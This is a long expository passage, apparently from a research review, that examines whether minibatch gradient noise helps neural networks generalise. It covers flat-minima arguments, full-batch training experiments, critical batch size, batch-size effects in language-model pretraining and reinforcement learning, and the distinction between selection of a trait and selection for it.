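Noise can also have a systematic effect without favouring any solution. In directions irrelevant to the task, random errors can move the weights far from their starting values, as in evolution strategies. Sclocchi and colleagues think this is why more noise leads to longer training and larger weights.

Suppose a classifier's score for an example is a useful weight w plus a useless weight u multiplied by a random feature that is either +1 or −1. Training stops when every example scores at least 1 in the right direction. If u is 0, w only has to reach 1. If noise has pushed u to 2, some examples score only w − 2, so w has to reach 3. Noise changes u whether or not the change improves the classifier, so it is closer to drift than to selection. The gradient then increases w to compensate.

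Sclocchi and colleagues measured both consequences in image classifiers trained to exactly zero loss. Training time, counted as the number of steps times the learning rate, grew in proportion to η/B. When the networks started in the "lazy" regime, where tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, the total change in the weights also grew roughly in proportion to η/B. In this regime, the noise level at which test error began to improve fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples.

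These tests varied the step size η and kept the batch size B fixed, which would normally make the effect of noise hard to separate from that of step size. However, a check showed that only the ratio η/B mattered at the batch sizes used. In principle, a run without noise could produce the same effect if something else made the weights grow.

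## Generalisation when a fixed dataset is used many times

An image classifier may train on the same pictures hundreds of times and fit them almost perfectly, yet still do well on new pictures. A popular explanation is that minibatch noise leads training to flat minima, and that networks at flat minima generalise better. Either claim could be true without the other, since noise might lead to flat minima that generalise no better than sharp ones, or flat minima might generalise better but be easy to reach without noise.

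### Large batches and sharp minima

Much of the evidence for this explanation goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017). Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches did worse on new data and converged to sharper minima. They proposed that small batches help by steering training towards flat minima.

Sclocchi and colleagues point out that the gap between small and large batches appears when runs have the same number of epochs, so large batches take fewer steps. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) closed much of the gap by giving moderately large batches more steps and adjusting the learning rate and batch normalisation. Shallue and colleagues (2018) found that large-batch training often still works, but that simple scaling rules don't predict the learning rate it needs.

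Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, describe two studies from 2020 that still found a gap. One of them, *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found it even after a search for the best learning rate. In the other, You and colleagues could not tune full-batch training to match SGD, however long it ran.

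*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* also helps to explain why large batches are hard to tune. It distinguishes a noise-dominated regime from a curvature-dominated one. With full batches, the curvature of the loss limits the learning rate, as in the quadratic example, where training diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/h. Beyond some batch size, a larger batch therefore means fewer steps per epoch, and the steps can't be made longer to compensate.

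Johannsen's *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) has the same confound. Johannsen trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs at seven batch sizes. Every SGD run fit the training images perfectly, and test accuracy fell from 85.5% with batches of 32 to 83.3% with batches of 2,048. But training with batches of 32 took about 125,000 updates, while training with batches of 2,048 took about 2,000. Johannsen raised the learning rate with the batch size but did not tune it separately for each size.

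Johannsen also measured sharpness as the largest curvature, which was 0.19 for a network trained with batches of 32 and 2.24 for one trained with batches of 1,024. This agrees with Keskar and colleagues, but the network with the larger batches was trained for only about 3,900 steps, so the difference could come from the noise, the number of steps or both.

The full-batch comparison is much weaker. Johannsen's full-batch run reached 32.7% on the test images, and Johannsen concludes that noise is "at minimum a necessary condition" for effective training in such networks. That run used 5,000 images instead of 50,000, a learning rate of 0.001, and 80 epochs, which means 80 updates with full batches. It got only 36.7% of its training images right. The network had barely started training, so the result is almost no evidence of how well a fully trained noiseless network would generalise.

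### The same function at different sharpness

Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, disputed the other half of the explanation, that flat minima generalise better. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the network's sharpness but not its output for any input.

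The earlier network with output w₁w₂ and correct answer 1 shows by how much. At a perfect fit, the curvature in the steepest direction is w₁² + w₂²:

| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Curvature | Curvature for proportional changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 2 |

The last network is 50 times as sharp as the first, but they compute the same function, so they must generalise equally well. Sharpness in this sense therefore can't cause bad generalisation. It might still help predict it, if training rarely ends at settings as lopsided as those in the last row.

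One fix is to measure how much the loss changes when each weight changes by a given percentage. The last column shows this measure, which is the same for all three networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) tested measures that are unaffected by rescaling on larger and more recent networks. These measures did not correlate well with generalisation. They correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

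Even the flattest possible solution may fail to generalise. In one task, the answer depends on whether two particular numbers in a long input have the same sign. For two-layer networks without biases (constants added to each neuron's input), all the flattest solutions provably generalise on this task. If the first layer has biases, at least one of the flattest solutions fails on every input outside the training set, so this small change to the architecture removes the guarantee.

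Against this, Geiping and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which flatness was the most promising predictor of generalisation. But flatness could predict generalisation without causing it. If a good learning rate makes networks both flatter and more accurate, flatness will predict accuracy among networks trained in the usual way, but making a network flatter by some other method may not make it more accurate.

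### Training with full batches

A direct way to find out whether noise is necessary is to remove it and then do everything possible to make the noiseless run succeed. Geiping and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Their SGD baseline was strong and well tuned, whereas full-batch training with the same settings did badly. They then changed the full-batch recipe in stages:

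| Training | Epochs | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

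The new schedule raised the learning rate to 0.4 over the first 400 updates and then lowered it to 0.1. The linear scaling rule would have given a rate of 39, far too high for stable training.

Clipping shortens the full gradient to a length of 0.25 whenever it is longer, without changing its direction. People often use clipping to guard against the occasional extreme minibatch. Here there were no minibatches, and clipping limited how far one update could move the network. Without it, the loss repeatedly shot up and recovered.

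The penalty is an explicit version of the implicit gradient penalty in SGD. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into fixed blocks and added to the loss η/4 times the average squared length of the blocks' gradients. Suppose the blocks in the four-example network are the pair with gradients 4 and 1 and the pair with gradients −1 and 0. Their average gradients are 2.5 and −0.5, and the average square is 3.25. The full gradient contributes 1 of this, and the difference between the blocks contributes 2.25. The penalty therefore uses the same differences that would have produced minibatch noise, but each step still uses the whole dataset, so no examples are chosen at random.

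Geiping and colleagues also added the penalty to SGD, to test whether it would help any training method. SGD then reached 95.81%, within the run-to-run variation of the original 95.70%, as one would expect if SGD already had the benefit. The doubled learning rate did not explain the gain either, since without the penalty it slightly lowered full-batch accuracy, to 93.75%.

The stages also show what kind of gap there was. Of the 20 points between SGD and the first full-batch run, longer training and clipping recovered about 18. At that stage, the full-batch network's training loss was similar to that of SGD. Most of the original gap was therefore a failure to train well in 300 updates. Less than 2 points remained between networks that fit their training data about equally well, and this is the part that the penalty and the higher learning rate closed. (The gain from each change might have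 been different in another order.)

The recipe worked on other architectures with little or no adjustment. A ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 reached 96.1% to 96.2% accuracy, slightly better than the 95.7% to 95.8% they reached with SGD. A VGG-16 needed a looser clipping limit and did slightly worse than with SGD, at 93.9% against 94.4%.

### Removing the rest of the randomness

The runs in the table still used random data augmentation, which both enlarges the dataset and makes the gradients noisy. To separate these effects, Geiping and colleagues made ten augmented versions of each image before training and trained on this fixed set of 500,000. With the starting parameters also fixed, runs could differ only through rounding. Full-batch training reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same enlarged dataset reached 95.20%.

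Without any augmentation, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17% and SGD reached 84.32%, but doubling SGD's learning rate raised its result to 90.07%. That single change turned a five-point advantage for noiseless training into a one-point disadvantage, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison that tunes only one method.

The main recipe needs about 20 times as many gradient calculations as SGD, because it makes ten times as many passes over the data and the penalty roughly doubles the work in each pass. With the enlarged dataset, it needs about 200 times as many. Geiping and colleagues call their method "highly inefficient" and don't recommend it for practical use.

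They also did not train SGD for 3,000 epochs with clipping, as they did the noiseless run. Their result shows that a noiseless run can match a strong SGD baseline, but not whether noise would improve the full recipe. Reshuffling the images between blocks in every epoch raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points in all five architectures, which hints that some randomness would help. But the blocks also determine which images batch normalisation processes together, so the gain may have little to do with the usual theories of gradient noise.

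Another of their controls used the same minibatches in the same order in every epoch, which removed most of the randomness. It reached 95.25%, half a point below ordinary SGD. Geiping and colleagues attribute this difference to batch normalisation too. With a form of normalisation that ignores the rest of the batch, the fixed order reached 94.44% and a new order each epoch reached 94.55%, a difference within the run-to-run variation. The fixed-order run still has minibatch noise, but repeating the same sequence of errors seems to work nearly as well as drawing new ones.

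### Putting the noise back

If noise helps, adding it to large-batch training should recover some of the benefit, but the kind of noise matters a good deal. Geiping and colleagues tried two simple forms in their first full-batch run. Accuracy was 75.42% without noise, 61.41% with additive noise and 79.25% with multiplicative noise. Li and colleagues brought full-gradient training almost level with SGD by adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance as minibatch noise. The two experiments used different settings, but together they suggest that noise of the wrong shape is not an adequate substitute for minibatch noise.

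Mori and Ueda avoided the problem by making the noise out of real minibatches. The weight α fixes how much their pair of batches amplifies the noise, so one can work out which ordinary batch size would have equally strong noise. They trained until the training loss fell below a fixed level, so no run stopped before it had fit the data:

| Task | Best ordinary batch size | Accuracy | Best α with batches of 5,000 | Batch size with equal noise | Accuracy |
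|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 900 | 90.17% | 3 | 385 | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88.05% | 10 | 28 | 88.26% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 600 | 61.40% | 5 | 122 | 61.53% |

These gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but the table shows that large batches can match small ones once the noise is restored. In every row, the best run with amplified noise had at least twice the noise variance of the best ordinary run. Matching the strength of the noise is therefore not enough to make the two methods equivalent.

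Amplified noise did better at more moderate batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, batches of 300 with α = 2 reached 88.77%, 0.7 points above the best ordinary run, and took about 15,900 steps instead of 24,500. The standard deviations were 0.30 and 0.18 points over ten runs each, so this gain is harder to attribute to chance. Mori and Ueda chose the best settings by test accuracy, which inflates all the accuracies somewhat.

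They also used Adam's default learning rate at every batch size. Their results show that noise helps large batches at that rate, but a better rate might have helped as well. At a fixed batch size, networks trained with more noise took more steps to reach the target loss, and this longer training could be part of how the noise helped.

### Where noise helps, hurts or does nothing

Sclocchi and colleagues trained each network until its loss was exactly zero, however long that took, so no run could do worse just from being stopped too early. They used the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once the network's score for it exceeds a set margin. When every example exceeds the margin, small changes to the weights usually leave the loss at zero.

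All the minima in these experiments are therefore flat, with or without noise. The amount of noise still changed the test error, so flatness cannot explain the change. This is some of the best evidence against the popular explanation that noise affects generalisation by leading training to flat minima.

Whether noise helped or hurt depended on the network, the data and the training regime. In the lazy regime, where tiny changes to the weights suffice, a fully connected network that learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits got slightly worse as noise increased, then better just before training became unstable. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, learned to tell animals from other CIFAR-10 pictures. With 1,024 training examples, noise only made it worse, but with more examples its accuracy also recovered at high noise.

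Both networks had their lowest test error outside the lazy regime, when they learned new features of the data. There, the best noise level was a roughly constant fraction of the highest level at which training still worked.

Very weak noise made no difference. The level at which noise began to matter fell as the training set grew, and for fully connected networks it fell more steeply outside the lazy regime. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the training set reduced this level to about 29% of its former value, compared with half in the lazy regime. A noise level that has no effect on a small dataset may therefore matter on a large one.

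Getting the network out of the lazy regime does not fully explain how noise affects accuracy. A smaller starting scale also gets the network out of that regime, but in the convolutional network with 1,024 examples, the smaller scale improved accuracy while more noise reduced it. Sclocchi and colleagues' linear model doesn't explain when noise helps either. In that model, more noise makes the useful and useless weights grow in the same proportion, so the boundary between the two classes stays as tilted as before, whereas more data reduces the tilt. Sclocchi and colleagues say that what decides whether noise helps or hurts is an open question.

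Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, varied the batch size and the learning rate and found three phases with different generalisation errors. With small batches, the noise dominates and only the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, matters. Beyond a critical batch size, the ratio is no longer all that matters, and a large first step shapes the rest of training. When η/B is low enough, SGD behaves like full-batch training. A researcher who raises the batch size and the learning rate together may therefore cross from the first phase into the second and mistake the effect of the first step for an effect of noise.

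### Networks found without gradient descent

A more radical test is to train without the gradient. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five test examples. Ordinary SGD does not end at such solutions, so something must keep it from them, and the usual candidates are the gradient and its noise.

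Chiang and colleagues then trained networks with several methods that never compute a gradient. The crudest draws all the parameters at random, repeatedly, until a network fits the training data. Such methods are practical only with very few training examples, but in that setting they found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gives some support from a larger network. The same image classifier, trained with 11 gradient methods and two others, generalised far better than a linear model in every case, although the results differed between methods.

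If even a blind search misses the bad solutions that exist, they may be rare. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, provided that a much smaller network could also explain the data.

A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each connected to 100 neurons in the layer before, but ten neurons are enough for the task. The 1,000 weights that lead into those ten need particular values, mostly near zero so as to shut out the other 90 neurons. The remaining 9,000 weights can have any value. If each of the 1,000 must fall within a certain tenth of its range, a random draw gets them all right with probability

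10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰

That is tiny, but a bad network is also unlikely to fit the data. If it is wrong on a fraction ε of all examples, it fits n random training examples with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 50,000 examples, this is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ once ε is above about 4.5%. Among networks that fit the training data, good ones will soon far outnumber those with error rates above this threshold. If all 10,000 weights needed particular values, the threshold would be 37%. The extra neurons raise the threshold only a little because most of their weights don't need particular values.

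The theorem allows for more error per weight than this, so it needs more data to guarantee the same accuracy. Madhow and Wang also extend it to datasets in which some of the labels are wrong. Nobody could carry out the random draw for a network of useful size, and the proof doesn't show that SGD behaves like a random draw. Random drawing also doesn't always do well. In matrix factorisation, a simple model that theorists use in place of neural networks, randomly drawn solutions generalise worse as the model gets wider, and random drawing is provably inferior to gradient descent. The drawn solutions do generalise better as the model gets deeper.

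These results make it unlikely that noise is the main reason networks generalise at all. They are weaker evidence about differences of a point or two between well-trained networks, where most experiments with noise find their effects.

### A benefit with several possible sources

Noise can cause a result without being necessary for it, as in the ridge example. It was a cause of the higher accuracy under Li and colleagues' settings, even though Geiping and colleagues succeeded with a different recipe.

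Good generalisation is not evidence that noise caused it, since a longer run, a gradient penalty or a different learning rate may lead to the same accuracy. Moving to very large batches won't necessarily make a network generalise worse, but it may if the engineer keeps the old settings.

The results also count against theories in which generalisation depends on random escapes from bad minima, because a deterministic run did equally well. They are consistent with theories in which the errors matter through their average effect, since Geiping and colleagues put that average effect into the loss and it worked roughly as predicted.

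Summers and Dinneen found that networks with equal accuracy can still differ. Geiping and colleagues compared accuracy and the shape of the loss around the final networks, which was similarly flat for SGD and for their full recipe. They did not compare the networks' answers to individual images or their behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of data, which varied so much among the fine-tuned BERT models. Noise may therefore be unnecessary for reaching 95.7% on CIFAR-10, but it may still affect which of the many networks with that accuracy training produces.

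## Generalisation when each example is seen once

Geiping and colleagues trained a network on a fixed set of images, using each image thousands of times. Most language-model pretraining uses each passage of text at most once. In this single-pass (or online) training, the noise is the error in estimating the gradient of the expected loss on new text, rather than the gradient of the loss on a fixed training set.

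Suppose a network with one parameter, θ, predicts numbers whose average over all possible data is 0. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the gradient is θ − x. If the training set is 4, 1, −1 and 0, full-batch training moves θ to their mean, 1, and keeps it there, although 0 would be better for new numbers. Minibatches from the same set keep θ moving around 1. If training never repeats a number, the gradient at any θ averages θ, so the average step is towards 0.

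With fresh data, the minibatch gradient g_B is an unbiased estimate of G, the gradient on the whole data distribution. The noise is now g_B − G, and the noiseless comparison is gradient descent on the loss over that distribution. Nobody can carry out that run exactly, but very large batches approximate it closely.

There is no fixed training set to overfit, so noise can't help by limiting memorisation. The noise could still affect which solution training reaches, because the loss has many minima.

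### Comparing batch sizes on fresh data

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this on two image tasks and one language task, each with fresh and with repeated data:

| Network | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNext-T | ImageNet | about 128,000 of its images |
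| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | C4, a large collection of web text | about 100 million tokens |

The "fresh" ImageNet run was only an imitation of single-pass training, since it made ten passes over the images with random augmentation.

Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps, so runs with larger batches used more data. In single-pass training this is a fair way to isolate noise. Each example affects the network only through the gradient of one step, so extra examples in a batch can do little except make that gradient more accurate. (Batch normalisation is an exception.)

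With fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss at the same step in all three tasks. With repeated data, they also had a lower loss at first, but then levelled off at a higher loss than small batches. So small batches had an implicit-bias advantage only when the data repeated. This result isn't trivial, because other kinds of regularisation can still help in a single pass. For example, a little weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m.

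When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images, the order reversed and larger batches did worse. A smaller batch allows more steps for the same number of images.

### The golden path

A lower loss with large batches has two possible explanations. Noise might lead training to a different and worse kind of solution, which Vyas and colleagues call a fork in the road. Under what they call the golden path hypothesis, runs with and without noise instead follow much the same path, and noise only slows them and scatters them around it.

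To tell these apart, they trained GPT-2 small with batches of 64 and raised the batch size to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss fell sharply and then followed the same curve as a run that had used 512 from the start, but shifted later in time. In the opposite experiment, they cut the batch size from 512 to 64 after 960 steps. The loss jumped and then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve. The image classifier behaved similarly.

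Two networks can have equal losses and still give different answers, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that networks assigned to each possible answer. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. If one network assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two possible answers and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

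Soon after the batch size increased, a formerly noisy network was at least as close to a low-noise network with the same loss as two low-noise networks with different seeds were to each other. Networks that stayed noisy remained further away. On CIFAR-5m, the result was the same when all runs started from the same parameters.

Either test could have given evidence for a fork, if the loss had stayed on a separate curve after the noise was removed or the distance had stayed above the baseline. The two tests can also disagree. Suppose half of all data has the earlier loss 1 + ½θ² and half has 1 − ½θ², and that the losses keep this form at every θ. The full gradient is zero everywhere, so a noiseless run that starts at θ = 1 stays there. SGD with a new example at each step and η = 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.9 or 1.1, and after 200 steps the median run is at θ = 0.37. If the noise is then removed,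 θ stops changing. The average loss is still 1, so the loss test would not detect a difference, but the losses on the two types of example have changed. Single-pass training therefore doesn't rule out a fork in principle, and Vyas and colleagues accept that their hypothesis fails in some settings.

The comparison of answers is also fairly coarse. It averages over test data, and for GPT-2 it used three pairs of runs. It could easily miss a behaviour that appeared in 10% of small-batch runs and 30% of large-batch runs. Its baseline is the distance between runs with different seeds, which may not be small.

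Their theorem covers a quadratic loss with noise of constant strength. In this setting, the average position of many SGD runs is exactly the position of a run without noise, and more noise raises the average loss. These assumptions exclude ridges and noise that varies with θ, the two features that let noise favour a solution in the earlier examples.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the noise does vary. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn and learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first. With two matrices and no noise, the learned strength w of a pattern of true strength s grows at the rate 2(s − w)w. Starting from w = 0.01, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 2 at time 1.3 and a pattern of strength 1 at time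 2.3.

Adding minibatch noise delayed the learning of each pattern but did not change the order in which the network learned them. When the labels had no errors, the noise in a pattern faded once the network had learned it, and training ended at the same point as it would without noise. The exact results assume that the matrices stay aligned and balanced, but experiments without these assumptions gave much the same results. Corlouer and colleagues also list contrary results, including a proof that noise leads a simpler type of linear network to solutions with fewer active weights.

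### Noise as a cost

If noise only slows training, the practical problem is how much to pay for reducing it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, gave the standard analysis. For one parameter with gradient g, curvature h and per-example variance σ², a step with learning rate η changes the expected loss by

−ηg² + ½η²h(g² + σ²/B)

Write R for σ²/g². The best learning rate is (1/h)/(1 + R/B), and with it the loss falls by

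(g²/2h)/(1 + R/B)

R is the gradient noise scale. (With many parameters, the full version weights each direction by its curvature, and the simple noise scale leaves the curvature out.) If R is 1,000, the formula gives:

| Batch size | Progress per step, relative to a noiseless step | Progress per example, relative to a tiny batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 9% |

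Doubling a batch well below R nearly doubles the progress of each step, so training needs little extra data, while doubling one well above R mostly wastes data. The critical batch size marks the change between the two in a real training run. McCandlish and colleagues define it as the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

They measured critical batch sizes from about 20, for a small network that compresses images of house numbers, to thousands or more for harder tasks. The simple noise scale usually predicted them to within an order of magnitude. It grew during training, as the gradient shrank, and depended on model size mainly because larger models reach a lower loss. *OpenGNS* (2026) likewise reports that newer text and image models of different sizes had roughly equal noise scales at equal training loss.

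The theory concerns only how fast the loss falls. McCandlish and colleagues say it has no bearing on generalisation, and that if noise were helpful, the critical batch size would be smaller than their formula implies.

Later work has made the noise scale look less reliable. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI measured the critical batch size directly in language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It started small, grew quickly and then levelled off. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the simple noise scale could be too low by orders of magnitude in these measurements. When the Allen Institute's researchers raised the batch size during training to match the critical size, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

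The critical batch size also grows with the length of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier measurements that gives a critical size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. This is about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and about 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

### Batches of one

If small batches cost only time, they should train language models well for a given amount of text. But researchers often found that they did worse. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trace this to Adam's β₂. If it stays fixed while the batch shrinks, Adam's memory of squared gradients covers less and less text. To keep the amount of text constant when the batch size changes from B to B*, they set

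β₂* = β₂^(B*/B)

Under this rule, a value of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. Marek and colleagues used the rule to repeat an earlier experiment in which small batches had done worse, and found that batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

They tried batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 on a model with 30 million parameters and 600 million tokens, tuning each optimiser at each size. All four optimisers did best with the smallest batches. They then tested larger models:

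| Model | Tokens | Results with batches of one, compared with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) at 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 2.5 billion | Adam equal, plain SGD slightly worse |
| GPT-3 design, 1.3 billion parameters | 10 billion | Adam better, plain SGD equal |

Plain SGD here had no momentum. The second comparison is less even because the AdamW run used published default settings, while Marek and colleagues tried four learning rates for SGD.

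These results may seem to contradict those of Vyas and colleagues, but the two groups held different things fixed. Marek and colleagues gave every batch size the same amount of text. For the GPT-2 model that means about 2.4 million steps with batches of one and fewer than 4,800 with batches of 512. Noise makes each step worse, and the extra steps more than compensate. They suggest that language models stop training far from a minimum, where the gradient is still large compared with the noise. (Batches of one or two used the hardware 30% to 70% less efficiently, so Marek and colleagues don't recommend them for speed.)

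By their rule, Adam may have been badly set in the small-batch runs where Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with momentum overtook it, because they kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout.

Noise doesn't explain Adam's usual advantage over SGD either. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models with both methods, using batches as large as the whole dataset and tuning the step size each time. The gap in training loss grew as the noise fell. With full batches, sign descent closed most of the gap by moving every parameter the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient.

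### Raising the batch size as noise grows

Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, propose that the right batch size depends on how far the parameters have moved. They model the variance of the gradient noise at distance r from the starting parameters as

v₀ + cr^a

and fit an exponent a of 0.98 for a model with 100 million parameters, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for 1 billion. Their program starts with small batches and multiplies the batch size by the predicted growth in variance, rounded up to a power of two. If the variance should be five times its starting value, the batch becomes eight times as large.

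They trained models of these sizes on 2, 12 and 20 billion tokens from C4, using each token at most once, and averaged three seeds:

| Model | Small batch: loss (steps) | Large batch: loss (steps) | Adaptive: loss (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 (30,518) | 3.514 (1,908) | 3.435 (2,673) |
| 600 million | 2.919 (183,106) | 2.871 (11,444) | 2.848 (14,824) |
| 1 billion | 2.685 (152,588) | 2.670 (4,769) | 2.633 (8,015) |

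The standard deviations were at most 0.01, so the gains are probably real, but the evidence that they come from controlling noise is weaker. Fazla and colleagues measured the variance after moving the parameters in random directions, without training, and a trained model at the same distance may be quite different. Their program also raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so the adaptive runs had a different learning-rate schedule too. They tuned the learning rate only for small batches. Marek and colleagues found that the square-root rule raises the learning rate too much. Going from a batch size of 1 to 1,024 required a learning rate about 3 times as high, not 32 times as the rule predicts.

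The small batches did worst in the two larger models, unlike in Marek and colleagues' experiments. Because β₂ mattered so much in those experiments, a search over learning rates alone can't show that noise caused the small batches to do worst.

None of this is direct evidence about the kind of solution that training reaches. A model with a lower loss after 20 billion tokens may only be further along the same path. In these pretraining studies, only Vyas and colleagues checked whether batch size changed the models' answers once their losses were equal.

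### Repeated text and fine-tuning

The conclusion that noise has no benefit shouldn't be extended to language models that repeat their data. In Vyas and colleagues' own runs on 100 million tokens of C4, small batches reached a lower loss than large ones. Larger batches repeat the text more often in the same number of steps, but overfitting late in training can't explain the gap because the comparison used the best loss each run reached.

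However, that model was small and was trained with the same learning rate at every batch size. Given Geiping and colleagues' results with images, some large-batch recipe might catch up. Marek and colleagues and Fazla and colleagues pretrained their language models in a single pass, so their results don't show what happens when text is repeated. Cattaneo and Shigida did study Adam with repeated text, and found that the effect of the noise depended on β₂.

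Fine-tuning usually repeats a small dataset too. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for five epochs on a set of mathematics problems. With β₂ adjusted, Adam worked as well with batches of one as with batches of 16. They wanted to save memory, and they compared scores on the task, not what the models had learned. Models with equal scores can still differ greatly, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models did. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether less noise would change how often a model learns one rule or another.

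### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the gradient has noise from the choice of prompts and more noise from the answers the model happens to write. With n prompts and m answers to each, its variance is

(variance between prompts)/n + (variance between answers)/(nm)

If the variance between prompts and the variance between answers to the same prompt are both 1, the variance of the gradient estimate is 0.03 with 64 prompts and one answer each, and 0.14 with 8 prompts and eight answers each. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports consistent measurements on a model with 7 billion parameters. For the same total number of answers, sampling eight per prompt made the gradient noisier, especially when the prompts came from several subjects.

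Noise from sampling answers can also change what a model ends up doing. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The full gradient is zero, so training without noise would leave the probabilities equal. If training raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward, chance pushes the model towards one answer or the other, much as drift can make one of two equally fit colours more common. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, prevents this because both adjusted rewards are then zero. Random errors in the scoring would reintroduce the effect.

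In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much batch size matters by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. They used 64 to 4,096 prompts per step, with eight answers to each, and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, test scores plotted against the number of answers used stayed close to a single curve, but the runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts departed from it. Over the lower range, the length of the gradient fell as the batch grew, almost as fast as it would if the gradient were pure noise. This suggests that most of each gradient was noise.

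Tuning also mattered here. When Li, Wang and colleagues doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score. Their curves were similar for 128 prompts with eight answers each and 64 prompts with 16 each, so the extra noise from using fewer prompts isn't always noticeable.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes earlier studies in which increasing the batch size beyond some point improved performance little or made it worse. These results alone are not evidence that noise is useful, because a larger batch means fewer updates for a fixed amount of data.

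Even with a very large batch, the estimated gradient may not approach the true one. PPO, an older method than GRPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. The critic reduces the variance of the gradient, but errors in its estimates add a bias, which averaging over more answers doesn't remove. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports that the ranking of PPO and GRPO can therefore reverse as the batch grows. In such a case, the two methods would follow different paths even without noise, and at most one of them could be following the true gradient.

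We can't tell from test scores whether noisy and less noisy reinforcement learning produce the same behaviour. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that their definition of equivalent batch sizes requires similar scores but allows the trained models to differ.

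## What training is said to select for

Models with equal scores can behave differently, so the fact that a trained model has a trait is not enough to show that training "selects for" it. The trait might have helped the model score well, or it might only have accompanied something else that did. Philosophers of biology make the same distinction, which Elliott Sober drew in the 1980s.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

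In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than individuals without it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Animals with hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, so selection of one trait is also selection of the other, but there was presumably selection only for pumping blood.

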